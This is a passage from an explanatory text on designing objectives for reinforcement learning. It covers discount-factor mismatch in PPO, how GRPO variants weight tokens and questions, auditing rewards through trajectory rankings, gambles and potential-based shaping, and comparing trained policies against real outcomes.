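Leaving out the factor does less harm if the policy has separate parameters for each state. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the shortened update still reaches the best discounted return for these policies if the calculations are exact and episodes can start in any state. For other policies, it shows that the error in the update's direction shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ.

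Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, restored the factor in PPO and compared the result with ordinary PPO on 12 tasks, which combined two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, with several discount factors. They scored the policies by discounted return, for which the restored factor is theoretically correct, but ordinary PPO still did better in 8 of the 12.

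The restored factor makes the algorithm give little weight to most of its data. At γ = 0.99, the weights in a run of 1,000 steps add up to only 100. Later steps may still help the neural network learn how the robot moves. To test this, the researchers built a third version that used the later steps only to train the network's shared layers, not to choose actions. It improved on the version with the restored factor in all 8 of those tasks and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5.

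They then reversed the sign of every reward after the step where γᵗ fell below 5% (step 59 at γ = 0.95). These later rewards hardly affect the discounted return, but ordinary PPO still learns from them at full weight. PPO with the factor restored now did far better in 10 of the 12 tasks. Leaving out the factor therefore works well only when late situations call for the same behaviour as early ones.

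Wang and colleagues also found that the shortened update sometimes learned faster at lower discount factors. With neural networks, the two versions generally became more alike as γ approached 1.

People who don't discount have another reason to leave out the factor. If γ is below 1 only as a setting of the algorithm, the problem's own discount factor is 1, so every decision should have a weight of 1. For example, a workshop agent that knows the end date has to learn separately to take a small order in the last five days. After 1,090 days at γ = 0.99, restoring the factor would give this decision a weight of about 1/57,000, so the agent would hardly learn it.

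The shortened update even maximises the average reward when the policy doesn't affect which states the agent visits, as in the earlier example of polishing on odd days and repairs on even days. At γ = 0.5, starting on an odd day, the exact gradient favours polishing, while the shortened update counts both kinds of day equally and favours repairs, which earn more per day.

### How GRPO turns marks into updates

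Similar choices about averages occur when developers train language models to solve problems. Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a widely used method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. An automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

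advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in a right answer more likely and every token in a wrong answer less likely. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens and then averages over the group. Like PPO, it limits how much each token's probability can change in one round.

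In the exact gradient of the success rate, each answer contributes its advantage multiplied by the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities, with no division by the answer's length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that both divisions change what the model learns.

### Dividing by the length of the answer

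Dividing by length spreads an answer's reward or penalty over its tokens. Each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty that a token of a wrong 100-token answer gets, so the update discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. It also encourages short right answers more than long ones, because each token in a short answer gets a larger share of the reward.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero model wrote longer answers as training went on, which many people took as a sign of improving reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that the division by length may explain part of this growth. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with GRPO and with a version they call Dr. GRPO, which leaves out both divisions. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even when the reward was improving more slowly. Dr. GRPO prevented this continued growth and made wrong answers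 on test questions much shorter, without loss of accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation using a simpler training method with the same kind of bias. Models trained on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than models trained only on right ones. But the bias doesn't affect every conclusion. When *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected method to repeat a comparison of training on right and wrong answers, the performance trends stayed the same.

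The code can also contain the error when the method's formula is correct. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO programs they checked do. They suspect programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every text fills a window of the same length, so dividing only rescales the update.

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, averages differently. According to descriptions of its formula, it adds up the contributions of all tokens in a group and divides by the number of tokens, so every token within the group has equal weight. But if one question leads to answers ten times as long as another's, each token in the longer answers has a tenth of the weight of a token in the shorter ones. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, so a token's weight doesn't depend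 on the length of the answers.

None of these averages represents a preference for short answers. A developer whose customers pay by the token, or dislike waiting, can subtract a penalty per token from the reward, so that others can see the penalty and discuss its size.

### Dividing by the spread of the marks

The division by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. Let p be the model's success rate on a question. Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't change the average direction of the update, so without the division the average update is the gradient ∇p, apart from a constant. In a very large group, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so with the division the average update is

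∇p/√(p(1 − p))

The question's weight is therefore 1/√(p(1 − p)). This is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%.

To find the objective behind this update, we need a function h(p) whose slope equals that weight. It is

h(p) = 2 arcsin √p

because the slope of arcsin x is 1/√(1 − x²) and the slope of √p is 1/(2√p). Multiplying 2 by both, with x = √p, gives 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over questions instead of the average of p. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this result, and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) analyses GRPO in a similar way.

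The new objective can rank models differently from average success rate. Suppose model A solves each of two questions 80% of the time, while model B always solves the first and solves the second 40% of the time. Their average success rates are 80% and 70%, but their arcsine scores are 2.21 and 2.26, so the GRPO objective ranks B higher. At low success rates, it tends to give higher scores to more even results. For example, it ranks a model that solves both questions 10% of the time above one that solves the first 25% of the time and never solves the second.

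Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine, or any other such function, to p itself. They point out that the same model maximises every increasing function of p if there is only one question, or if the model can learn to answer every question perfectly. The choice matters when training stops before that point or when improving on some questions makes the model worse at others.

### Groups of eight

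Real groups are small, which weakens the effect. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight contains no right answer 92% of the time. In those groups all advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. The question's average weight is about 2.6 instead of 10, while a question with a 50% success rate has an average weight of 1.9. For a group of size G, the weight approaches √(G − 1) as the success rate p approaches 0, so it can reach 10 only in groups of more than 100.

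*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates these effects for 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of groups would be all correct or all wrong. With groups of 64, 17% still would be. In very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 13.9% of the training, and dividing by the standard deviation would raise that share to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, it raised the share only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

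Even this modest change helped with hard questions in the simulation. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of questions was 99% with GRPO and 88% with the version without the division. But each simulated question had its own parameter, so learning one could not interfere with learning another, whereas in a language model it can.

DAPO discards groups of answers that are all correct or all incorrect and draws more groups to replace them. If the replacements are for new questions from the same collection, each update gets larger but the questions' relative weights don't change. If the program instead keeps drawing answers to the same question until the group is mixed, the objective changes. With groups of eight, a question the model answers correctly 1% of the time would then have a weight of about 34, while one it answers correctly 50% of the time would stay at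 1.9.

Programs that use the same named method can implement different versions of it. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026) both train with DAPO and divide by the standard deviation, but only the first discards uniform groups.

Discarding questions can also remove bad data. *LongZero* (2026) has a model write its own training questions and keeps only those it answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. This filter kept 13.1% of the questions for one model and 17.7% for another. Questions that a model always failed were often faulty, for example because two documents gave conflicting values for the same fact. A training rule that upweights questions with very low success rates may therefore also upweight questions with wrong answer keys.

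### One try or the best of several

Sometimes a user can try several answers and keep one that works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose one model solves each of two questions 40% of the time, while another always solves the first question and solves the second 10% of the time. With one try per question, the second model has the higher average solve rate, 55% to 40%. With eight tries, the first model does, 98% to 78%.

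Developers can train for pass@k directly. Training then weights each question by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, the slope of pass@k with respect to the model's success rate p. Once a model solves a question half of the time, ten attempts all fail less than once in 1,000, so raising its success rate further is redundant for this objective, as *RSPO* (2025) notes.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) provides an estimate of the gradient that is correct on average. The method also gives wrong answers some reward, because a wrong answer can belong to a set that contains a right one. If two of eight answers are right and k is 4, right answers get 0.5 and wrong ones 0.36. Rewarding wrong answers narrows the gap between them and right answers, which encourages variety. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) develops a new estimate for tasks where answers are scored rather than marked right or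 wrong and the user keeps the highest-scoring one.

Training a model to solve a problem within several tries can lower its success rate on a single try. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, to maximise pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight answers is correct. They tested it on 500 problems that it had not trained on, with 32 answers per problem, and averaged the results over five training runs. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while the success rate with one try fell from 70.1% to 67.7%.

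Raising p on any single question improves both objectives. They conflict because all questions share the model's parameters. An update that helps with a hard question can hurt performance on easier ones, and training for pass@8 gives hard questions much more weight. Barakat and colleagues found that the two objectives' gradients were slightly aligned at the start and increasingly opposed later. This needn't happen with every set of questions, because training on hard questions can also build skills that help with easy ones.

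*POPE* (2026) describes a concern that training a model to succeed on one try may improve its performance on some problems too far, at the expense of finding any right answers to others, and tests training for pass@k as a possible fix.

The table compares the weight each objective gives to a question. Rejection sampling means training only on right answers, with equal total weight for each question that has at least one. Davis and Recht show that the rejection-sampling objective is close to the logarithm of p.

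| Objective for each question | Weight at p = 1% | Weight at p = 50% | Weight at p = 99% | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (Dr. GRPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Users who take the first answer and value every question equally |
| 2 arcsin √p (GRPO, very large groups) | 10 | 2 | 10 | Developers who want extra effort on both very hard and nearly solved questions |
| log p (rejection sampling, many answers) | 100 | 2 | 1 | Developers who want some success on every question |
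| pass@8 | 7.5 | 0.06 | almost 0 | Users who can check eight answers and keep a right one |

A programmer with reliable tests may be able to use eight attempts, but a patient asking a medical question usually can't tell which of eight answers is right and needs the first one to be good. Barakat and colleagues add that time and cost limit many services to a single attempt. Even where pass@8 is the right measure, the user needs a checker about as good as the one used in training.

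### What to look for in a training script

| Find the code that | Then check |
|---|---|
| Passes rewards to the learning algorithm | Does it clip, shift or rescale them? In the workshop, a large order should still be worth four times as much as a small one. |
| Ends or restarts a run | Does it use a value of 0 only after real endings, and the estimated value of the last state after a time limit? |
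| Applies γ | Does γ appear only in the returns, or also as a weight γᵗ on each decision? Do late decisions matter to the stakeholders? |
| Averages over tokens | Does it divide by each answer's own length, by the group's total or by a constant? |
| Divides by a standard deviation | Does it calculate one for each question, which changes their relative weights, or one for the whole batch, which mostly rescales the update? |
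| Discards questions or groups | Does it replace them with new questions or with more answers to the same ones? Has anyone checked the questions that the model always fails? |
| Scores several answers together | Does it reward the best of k, and will users have k tries and a way to recognise a right answer? |
| Records progress | Does it plot the original rewards or the altered ones? |

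## Auditing the objective before training

Designers can find many faults in an objective before training by doing arithmetic on a few written examples. They ask stakeholders which of several outcomes they prefer, compute how the objective ranks the same outcomes, and look for differences.

### Ranking a few trajectories

The designers write down some trajectories that differ in ways the stakeholders care about, including a bad one and one in which the agent does nothing. The stakeholders rank them without seeing any returns. The designers then compute the returns and look for pairs in which the trajectory the stakeholders ranked higher has the lower return.

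For the workshop, four records of 30 days are enough to test three candidate objectives. The owner ranks the records by income.

| What the workshop does in 30 days | Income | Return with 1 per finished order | Discounted income, γ = 0.8 | Discounted income, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three large orders | 60 | 3 | 3.00 | 49.7 |
| One large order, then four small ones | 40 | 5 | 3.01 | 34.4 |
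| Six small orders | 30 | 6 | 3.04 | 25.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order count and the discounted income at γ = 0.8 both rank the first three records in the reverse of the correct order. The ranking is right at γ = 0.99, but 30 days is too short to include the machine that raises the price of large orders, and an agent with this discount factor turns that machine down. At least one pair of trajectories should therefore be long enough to include the slowest consequence that matters.

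Equal returns also show what the reward omits. If two records differ only in whether the haulier delivered on time, and their returns are equal, the reward does not account for lateness.

### Offering a gamble

An objective can rank every single outcome correctly and still accept too much risk. In the earlier driving example, success returned 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, and driving beat staying parked whenever fewer than one trip in six ended in a crash. To find such a break-even point, the designers take a good, a safe and a bad outcome and calculate the chance of the good one at which gambling and playing safe have equal expected returns:

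p = (G_safe − G_bad)/(G_good − G_bad)

Here p is 50/60, or five successes for every crash. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, this means one crash every 55 km, a figure that people without training can judge. The designers can also work backwards. If stakeholders accept one crash in 10,000 trips, a crash must have a return of −99,990.

Suppose the workshop can take a large order from a new customer who may not pay. It could instead spend the same ten days on two small orders, which bring in 10 for certain. With income as the reward, the two options tie when the chance of non-payment is 50%. That suits an owner who cares only about average income. If the owner would refuse the large order at a 20% chance of non-payment, either they have described their attitude to risk incorrectly or the objective doesn't match it.

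### Putting the expected return into words

Knox recommends rewards whose expected return people can interpret as a simple quantity, such as the mean time to a goal. The designers state the quantity with its unit and ask whether anyone wants more of it. The workshop's owner would immediately object to "the mean number of finished orders".

One of Knox's examples is a grid on which an agent should reach a goal quickly. If every move towards the goal earns 1 and every other move earns 0, the expected return is the mean number of moves towards the goal. The policy that maximises this return never reaches the goal, because the agent can keep earning reward by repeatedly stepping away and back. A reward of 0 for moves towards the goal and −1 for all others works better, since the agent minimises its wrong moves. But it relies on the designer knowing which moves are right, and it fails if the goal's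 location changes.

As explained earlier, a discounted return can be read as the mean total income of a business that has a constant chance of closing each day. At γ = 0.99, that chance is 1%. The designers can ask the owner whether this describes the business.

Some returns have no sensible unit. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, adds the metres travelled to 0.05 times the change in speed in km/h, then subtracts penalties for leaving the lane, driving on the pavement and collision damage. Damage runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.00002, so the maximum damage penalty equals the reward for travelling 0.02 millimetres.

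### An audit of published driving rewards

That description of CARLA's reward comes from *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023), which reports the results of applying tests like these to published research. Knox and colleagues collected all the papers they could find on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They found 13, added six from respected venues closer to the subject, and arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they got the missing details by emailing the papers' authors.

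They then estimated undiscounted returns for three trajectories: a completed trip, a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. Collisions were impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine rewards to compare. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. The table shows three of those seven and the other two.

| Reward from | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Complete trip |
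|---|---|---|---|
| The CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, a system for city driving | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| A system that plans manoeuvres in two layers | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| A study of crossing intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the last crash, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Their later calculation includes it.)

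In CIRL, the car receives a reward equal to its speed in km/h every tenth of a second, so at 60 km/h it receives 60 per step. The penalty of 100 for hitting another vehicle therefore equals the reward for a sixth of a second of driving at that speed.

The two rewards that passed this test failed the gamble. Under the intersection study's reward, driving scores the same as staying parked at about five safe crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the break-even rate is one crash every 0.11 km. For LeTS-Drive, it is one every 1.02 km. The human crash rates below, included for comparison, come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which covers the United States in 2014 and 2015.

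| Reward or driver | Kilometres per collision |
|---|---|
| Intersection study, break-even point | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive, break-even point | 1.02 |
| Drunk drivers aged 16–17 (rough estimate) | 3,000 |
| Drivers aged 16–17 | 112,000 |
| Drivers aged 50–59 | 511,000 |
| Drivers aged 60–69 | 668,000 |

Knox and colleagues get the estimate for drunk teenagers by assuming that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. They use drivers in their fifties as the safest group, although the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reports a lower crash rate for those in their sixties.

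The comparison is rough because the human figures count only crashes reported to the police, and a kilometre of intersections is more dangerous than an average kilometre. Knox and colleagues also had to assume the length of several routes. One of the seven rewards that scored the crash higher was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But none of this could account for a gap of five orders of magnitude between the crash rate allowed by the stricter of the two rewards and the crash rate of sober teenage drivers.

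Knox and colleagues argue that the task should determine how much risk is acceptable, however well the current policy drives. A researcher might still choose a light penalty because an untrained policy that is penalized too heavily for crashing learns never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. To match drivers in their fifties, the intersection study would have to change the return for a crash from about −10 to about −46 million, and an algorithm that clips rewards would turn that penalty back into −1.

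They also checked the ten rewards for missing concerns. Their list includes progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car, and each reward lacked at least one. Adding a concern isn't always simple. For example, if a reward gives a fixed amount per kilometre of progress, a taxi that always stops halfway has the same expected return as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though most passengers would prefer the second. Two terms also shouldn't count the same harm twice, as a collision penalty and a charge for repairs may do.

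Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the objective in money, so that designers can combine the terms without inventing weights. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per life saved.

### Rewards that give hints

Designers often add rewards for behaviour they think leads to success, so that the agent gets feedback before the final result. Knox and colleagues found this practice, called reward shaping, in 13 of the 19 papers and arguably in two more. The rewards encouraged cars to stay in the centre of the lane, overtake, keep their distance or avoid changing lanes. Encouraging these behaviours is usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

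Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten studied closely. None of the eight separated the hints from the reward for the real goal or discussed whether the hints could change the best policy. Two acknowledged the shaping, and one of those reported that it had a harmful effect, keeping the racing car in the middle of the track even where another line was faster.

Potential-based shaping is a way to give hints without changing the ranking of policies. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

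r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it enters a state with a high potential and gives the gain back when it leaves, much like the rewards for changes in value that solved the problem of the intermediate state earlier. Over an endless trajectory each potential appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, and the discounting makes the two cancel. Only the first one remains:

new return = old return − Φ(s₀)

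Trajectories that start in the same state all shift by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

In the workshop, the potential could be 2 for each day already spent on a large order, 1 for each day already spent on a small one, and 0 when the bench is free. Without discounting, each day of a large order then earns 2, including the tenth, when the agent receives the payment of 20 and gives back the 18 it has accumulated. Each day of a small order earns 1. The agent gets feedback daily instead of waiting for the payment, and the total per order is unchanged.

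The method has conditions, which according to Knox people often overlook.

The shaping formula must use the same discount factor as the objective. Suppose the designers use the daily rewards of 2 and 1 but train at γ = 0.8. The discounted returns are then 10 for large orders and 5 for small ones, so large orders rank first, whereas the original payments rank small orders first at this γ. This reversal happens to help the owner. If the formula also uses 0.8, the returns go back to 3.01 for large orders and 3.05 for small ones, and small orders rank first again, because shaping with the matching discount factor preserves the original ranking even when that ranking is wrong.

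If the task ends, the last state must have a potential of 0. Otherwise the agent keeps a gain that the last step should have cancelled. For example, five days before the end of the owner's three years, an agent would collect 10 in hints for starting a large order that nobody will pay for, but only 5 for finishing a small one.

The trajectories must also start in the same state, or have the same probability of starting in each state. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that if those probabilities differ, some potential can reverse the ranking. Suppose one ten-day record starts with a free bench and contains one large order, worth 20. Another starts with a large order that needs one more day, adds a small order and then stops, for a total of 25. Shaping subtracts nothing from the first and 18 from the second, so the totals become 20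 and 7 and the first record now ranks higher.

Knox advises designers to write the reward for the goal first and keep any hints in a separate function. They can then run the ranking and gambling tests on the goal reward alone.

### A score for agreement

With many trajectories, designers may want to sum up how well two rankings agree. Muslimani and colleagues propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is Kendall's rank correlation with an adjustment for ties:

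σ = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the stakeholder and the objective rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the objective, and Y is the number that tie only for the stakeholder. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. It works with gambles as well as single trajectories, and the stakeholder needn't compare every pair.

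In the driving example, a stakeholder would probably rank a successful trip first, then staying parked, then a gamble with a 10% chance of a crash, and a certain crash last. The returns, in the same order, are 10, 0, 4 and −50. Only one of the six pairs, staying parked and the gamble, is ranked wrongly, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the workshop's four records are ranked by the count of orders, three pairs are right and three are wrong, so the score is 0.

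Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the score. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it either if the task is endless, and potential-based shaping doesn't change it if the trajectories in each pair start in the same way.

The score doesn't depend on which pairs of outcomes the objective ranks wrongly. Suppose a stakeholder ranks four outcomes A, B, C, D from best to worst. An objective that ranks them B, A, C, D scores 0.67 but puts the wrong outcome first, while one that ranks them A, D, C, B scores 0 but puts the right outcome first. The second objective is better if training will reach the best policy, but if training may stop early, its poor ranking of the other outcomes matters too. The score also doesn't reflect how serious a mistake is, so swapping two nearly equal incomes lowers it as much as ranking a crash above a parked car. It can also stay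 high when the reward omits something stakeholders care about. If five pairs agree and the sixth ties only because the reward ignores lateness, the score is 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91. Designers should therefore read the list of mismatched pairs as well as the score.

The choice of trajectories matters even more. Muslimani and colleagues suggest including clearly different kinds of behaviour, for example from agents at different stages of training. This requires some training, but not a finished policy. To test how many trajectories are enough, they used Hungry-Thirsty, the grid with food and water from the study of trial-and-error rewards. For 54 reward functions, they compared the scores from small samples with those from 1,200 trajectories. The average rank correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100.

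All these trajectories came from agents that were learning to maximise the real outcome measure. An agent trained on a faulty reward may behave in a way that none of them did, and more samples from the same source would not reveal it. The designers should add a few trajectories of their own, meant to earn a high return while failing at the task.

Muslimani and colleagues also tested whether the score helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning saw pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty and an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Under three conditions, they picked the reward function in each pair that better fitted the ranking.

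| What participants saw | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Workload (1 to 7) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| Also the score | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| Also the score and a plot of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The differences in success and workload are statistically significant, but those in time are not. The times also exclude the work of producing the ranking. Without the score, 55% of participants did no better than chance, even though most of the choices were between a usable reward and a nearly useless one. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward avoided hunger for an average of only one or two of the 200 steps, while agents trained on the better one avoided it for about 30 to 52.

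The study is small, and its conditions favoured the score. The "expert" ranking came from the outcome measure itself, so it contained no errors or contradictions. Participants also chose between finished rewards instead of writing their own. The results support using the score to pick from a shortlist, but give little evidence about whether it helps someone write a good reward.

### When a trusted reward already exists

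Other researchers measure the distance between two reward functions without a human ranking. Muslimani and colleagues describe two such measures, by Gleave and colleagues (2021) and Wulfe and colleagues (2022). Both give a degree of difference instead of a yes or no, and neither changes under potential-based shaping. Such measures matter because comparing raw reward values can mislead. Suppose the workshop's true payments are 5 and 20. A reward of 5 and 9 is numerically closer to them than a reward of 5 and 200, but it wrongly ranks small orders above large ones, at 1 a day to 0.9. The reward of 5 and 200 ranks the two sizes correctly.

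Both measures need the true reward as a reference, which someone designing a new objective doesn't have. They are useful when designers trust a reward but need to check a replacement, such as a version with hints or one learned from data, because the original is too slow or too sparse for training. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can also check a replacement, using the trusted reward to rank trajectories, but it covers only the trajectories in the sample.

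### How far to trust people's rankings

All the tests that use human judgement assume that people's answers reflect what they want. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues show that answers also depend on how people are asked. Their participants learned the rules of a delivery game, including its rewards, and then compared pairs of short drives.

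People can judge an unfinished record in different ways. In one six-day record from the workshop, the bench finishes a small order and spends a day on a large one. In another, it spends all six days on a large order. The first has earned 5 so far and the second nothing. But if the workshop takes only large orders from then on, the second ends up 5 ahead in the long run, because the five days spent on the small order would have been worth 10 on a large one.

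In the first experiment, the researchers showed a number next to each drive without telling people to use it. One group of 39 saw the reward collected so far, and another of 43 saw how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Compared with a control group of 42, both groups gave answers closer to the number they saw. Teaching people in groups of ten to calculate one of the numbers had a similar effect. When the game changed after the lesson, only those who had learned to add up rewards still answered differently from the control group.

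The wording of the question had some effect on the answers. With nine people per group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", rather than which path they preferred, shifted answers significantly towards the reward collected so far. Asking which path reflected better decision-making shifted answers only slightly, and not significantly. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to draw attention to expected results made answers fit the quality of the decisions significantly better.

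Designers should therefore show complete trajectories where they can, or end both trajectories at the same state, so that people needn't guess what comes next. They should also ask about results, because a return measures what happened, not whether the choice was wise. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high return. To learn whether people think buying tickets is a good policy, designers should use the gambling test, where people see the odds.

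Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence that raters apply the same principles differently, and that people change their answers when they believe they are training a system. Knox and colleagues largely avoided these problems by testing only whether an objective ranks crashing below staying parked, a judgment nearly everyone shares. Designers can also start with such pairs, since an objective that reverses the ranking is clearly faulty.

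For closer comparisons, the designers can ask about some pairs twice, in shuffled order. If people answer each question wrongly 10% of the time, independently, about 18% of repeated answers will differ from the first. Even a perfect objective would then score only about 0.8 on average, so trying to raise the score further would mean fitting the reward to people's mistakes. When several stakeholders rank the trajectories, the designers should calculate a separate score for each.

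## Testing the trained policy against the real outcome

Training may find behaviour that nobody anticipated and that the written examples don't cover, or it may fail to find the behaviour that the objective ranks highest. The designers therefore also have to run the trained policy and measure the real outcome.

### Splitting the objective gap

Suppose the workshop's agent trains at γ = 0.8. It learns to take only small orders, but it also leaves the bench idle one day in twenty, so it earns 0.95 a day. Small orders without idle days would earn 1 a day, and large orders would earn 2. The objective gap is therefore 1.05 a day, and it splits as follows:

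J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(π₀)] + [J(π₀) − J(π̂)]

2 − 0.95 = (2 − 1) + (1 − 0.95)

On the outcome measure J, the best policy π* scores 1.00 a day more than π₀, the policy that maximises the training objective. This difference is the specification gap. The trained policy π̂ scores 0.05 a day less than π₀, and this difference is the optimisation gap. More training can recover only the 0.05. To recover the other 1.00, the designers have to raise the discount factor γ above 0.803.

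The specification gap can't be negative, because no policy does better than the best one, but the optimisation gap can be. For example, if training at γ = 0.8 stops while the agent still takes large orders half the time, the agent earns 1.67 a day and the optimisation gap is −0.67. Further training would then cost the owner money.

### Solving a small version exactly

To calculate the split, designers need to know π* and π₀, which is seldom possible for a large system. But they can often build a small version of the task and list all its states, actions, probabilities and rewards. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the values of later states to the best action in earlier ones, then finds the policy with the best outcome. The designers run it again with the training objective's rewards and discount factor, and score the resulting policy on the outcome measure. The specification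 gap is the amount by which this score falls short of the best outcome. They then train a policy on the small version with their usual algorithm, and any further drop in the outcome score is the optimisation gap.

The small version must include slow decisions, such as whether to install the machine that raises the price of large orders. At γ = 0.99, a perfectly trained policy falls 475 short of the best three-year plan when the machine is available, but only 5 short when it isn't.

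Cho, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations*, solve two small artificial problems exactly and track how far their learning method falls short of the best policy. They measure the shortfall on the discounted objective, so it shows how well the method optimises that objective but not whether the objective matches what stakeholders want.

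In the full system, designers can at least score a few simple rules on both measures. The table does this for the workshop at γ = 0.8. It assumes that the trained agent's idle days come from waiting a day with probability 5/24 whenever the bench is free.

| Policy | Income per day | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 0.95 | 2.83 |
| Small orders, no idle days | 1 | 3.05 |
| Large orders | 2 | 3.01 |

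Small orders without idle days beat the trained policy on both measures, so training has not finished. Large orders earn twice as much as small ones but have a lower discounted return, so finishing the training won't lead to large orders. A designer who compared the trained policy only with large orders would see that large orders score higher on both measures, and might wrongly conclude that more training is enough.

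Any rule that earns more than the trained policy also gives a minimum for the objective gap, even if nobody knows the best policy.

### Running a fair comparison

The designers should choose the outcome measure before they see any results, or they may be tempted to pick one that favours the new policy. For the workshop, they could use undiscounted profit over three years and also report the share of late orders.

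They then run every policy, and at least one simple rule, for several times the length of the longest cycle. In an 8-day test, a small order earns 5 and a large order earns nothing. In a 19-day test, large orders seem to earn only 1.05 a day, because the second one is a day short of completion. They average 1.82 a day after 99 days and 1.99 after three years. Even 100 days would be too short to judge the machine.

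A policy may do badly at first because stocks are empty or because it is still learning. Designers should report this start-up period separately. Leaving it out gives a better estimate of the long-run rate, but the poor early performance still affects the owner.

All policies should face the same random events, such as the same customers arriving on the same days. The designers can then calculate the difference between two policies in each run and average these differences. If A and B are the profits of the two policies,

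Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

Suppose each policy's three-year profit has a standard deviation of 100, and the two profits have a correlation of 0.9 when the policies face the same events. With 30 runs, the 95% interval for the difference in mean profit is about ±17. If the policies faced separate random events, the interval would be about ±52, and the designers would need roughly ten times as many runs to narrow it to ±17.

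Designers should repeat the training as well as the test, because two training runs with the same settings can produce different policies. They should also train with several discount factors and proxy weights, and score all the policies on the same outcome measure. A large jump in profit between two settings, such as the one between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999 when the machine is available, means the setting affects a decision the owner cares about. Designers should then run a new test of the policy with the best score, because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

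### Finding where the score and the outcome part

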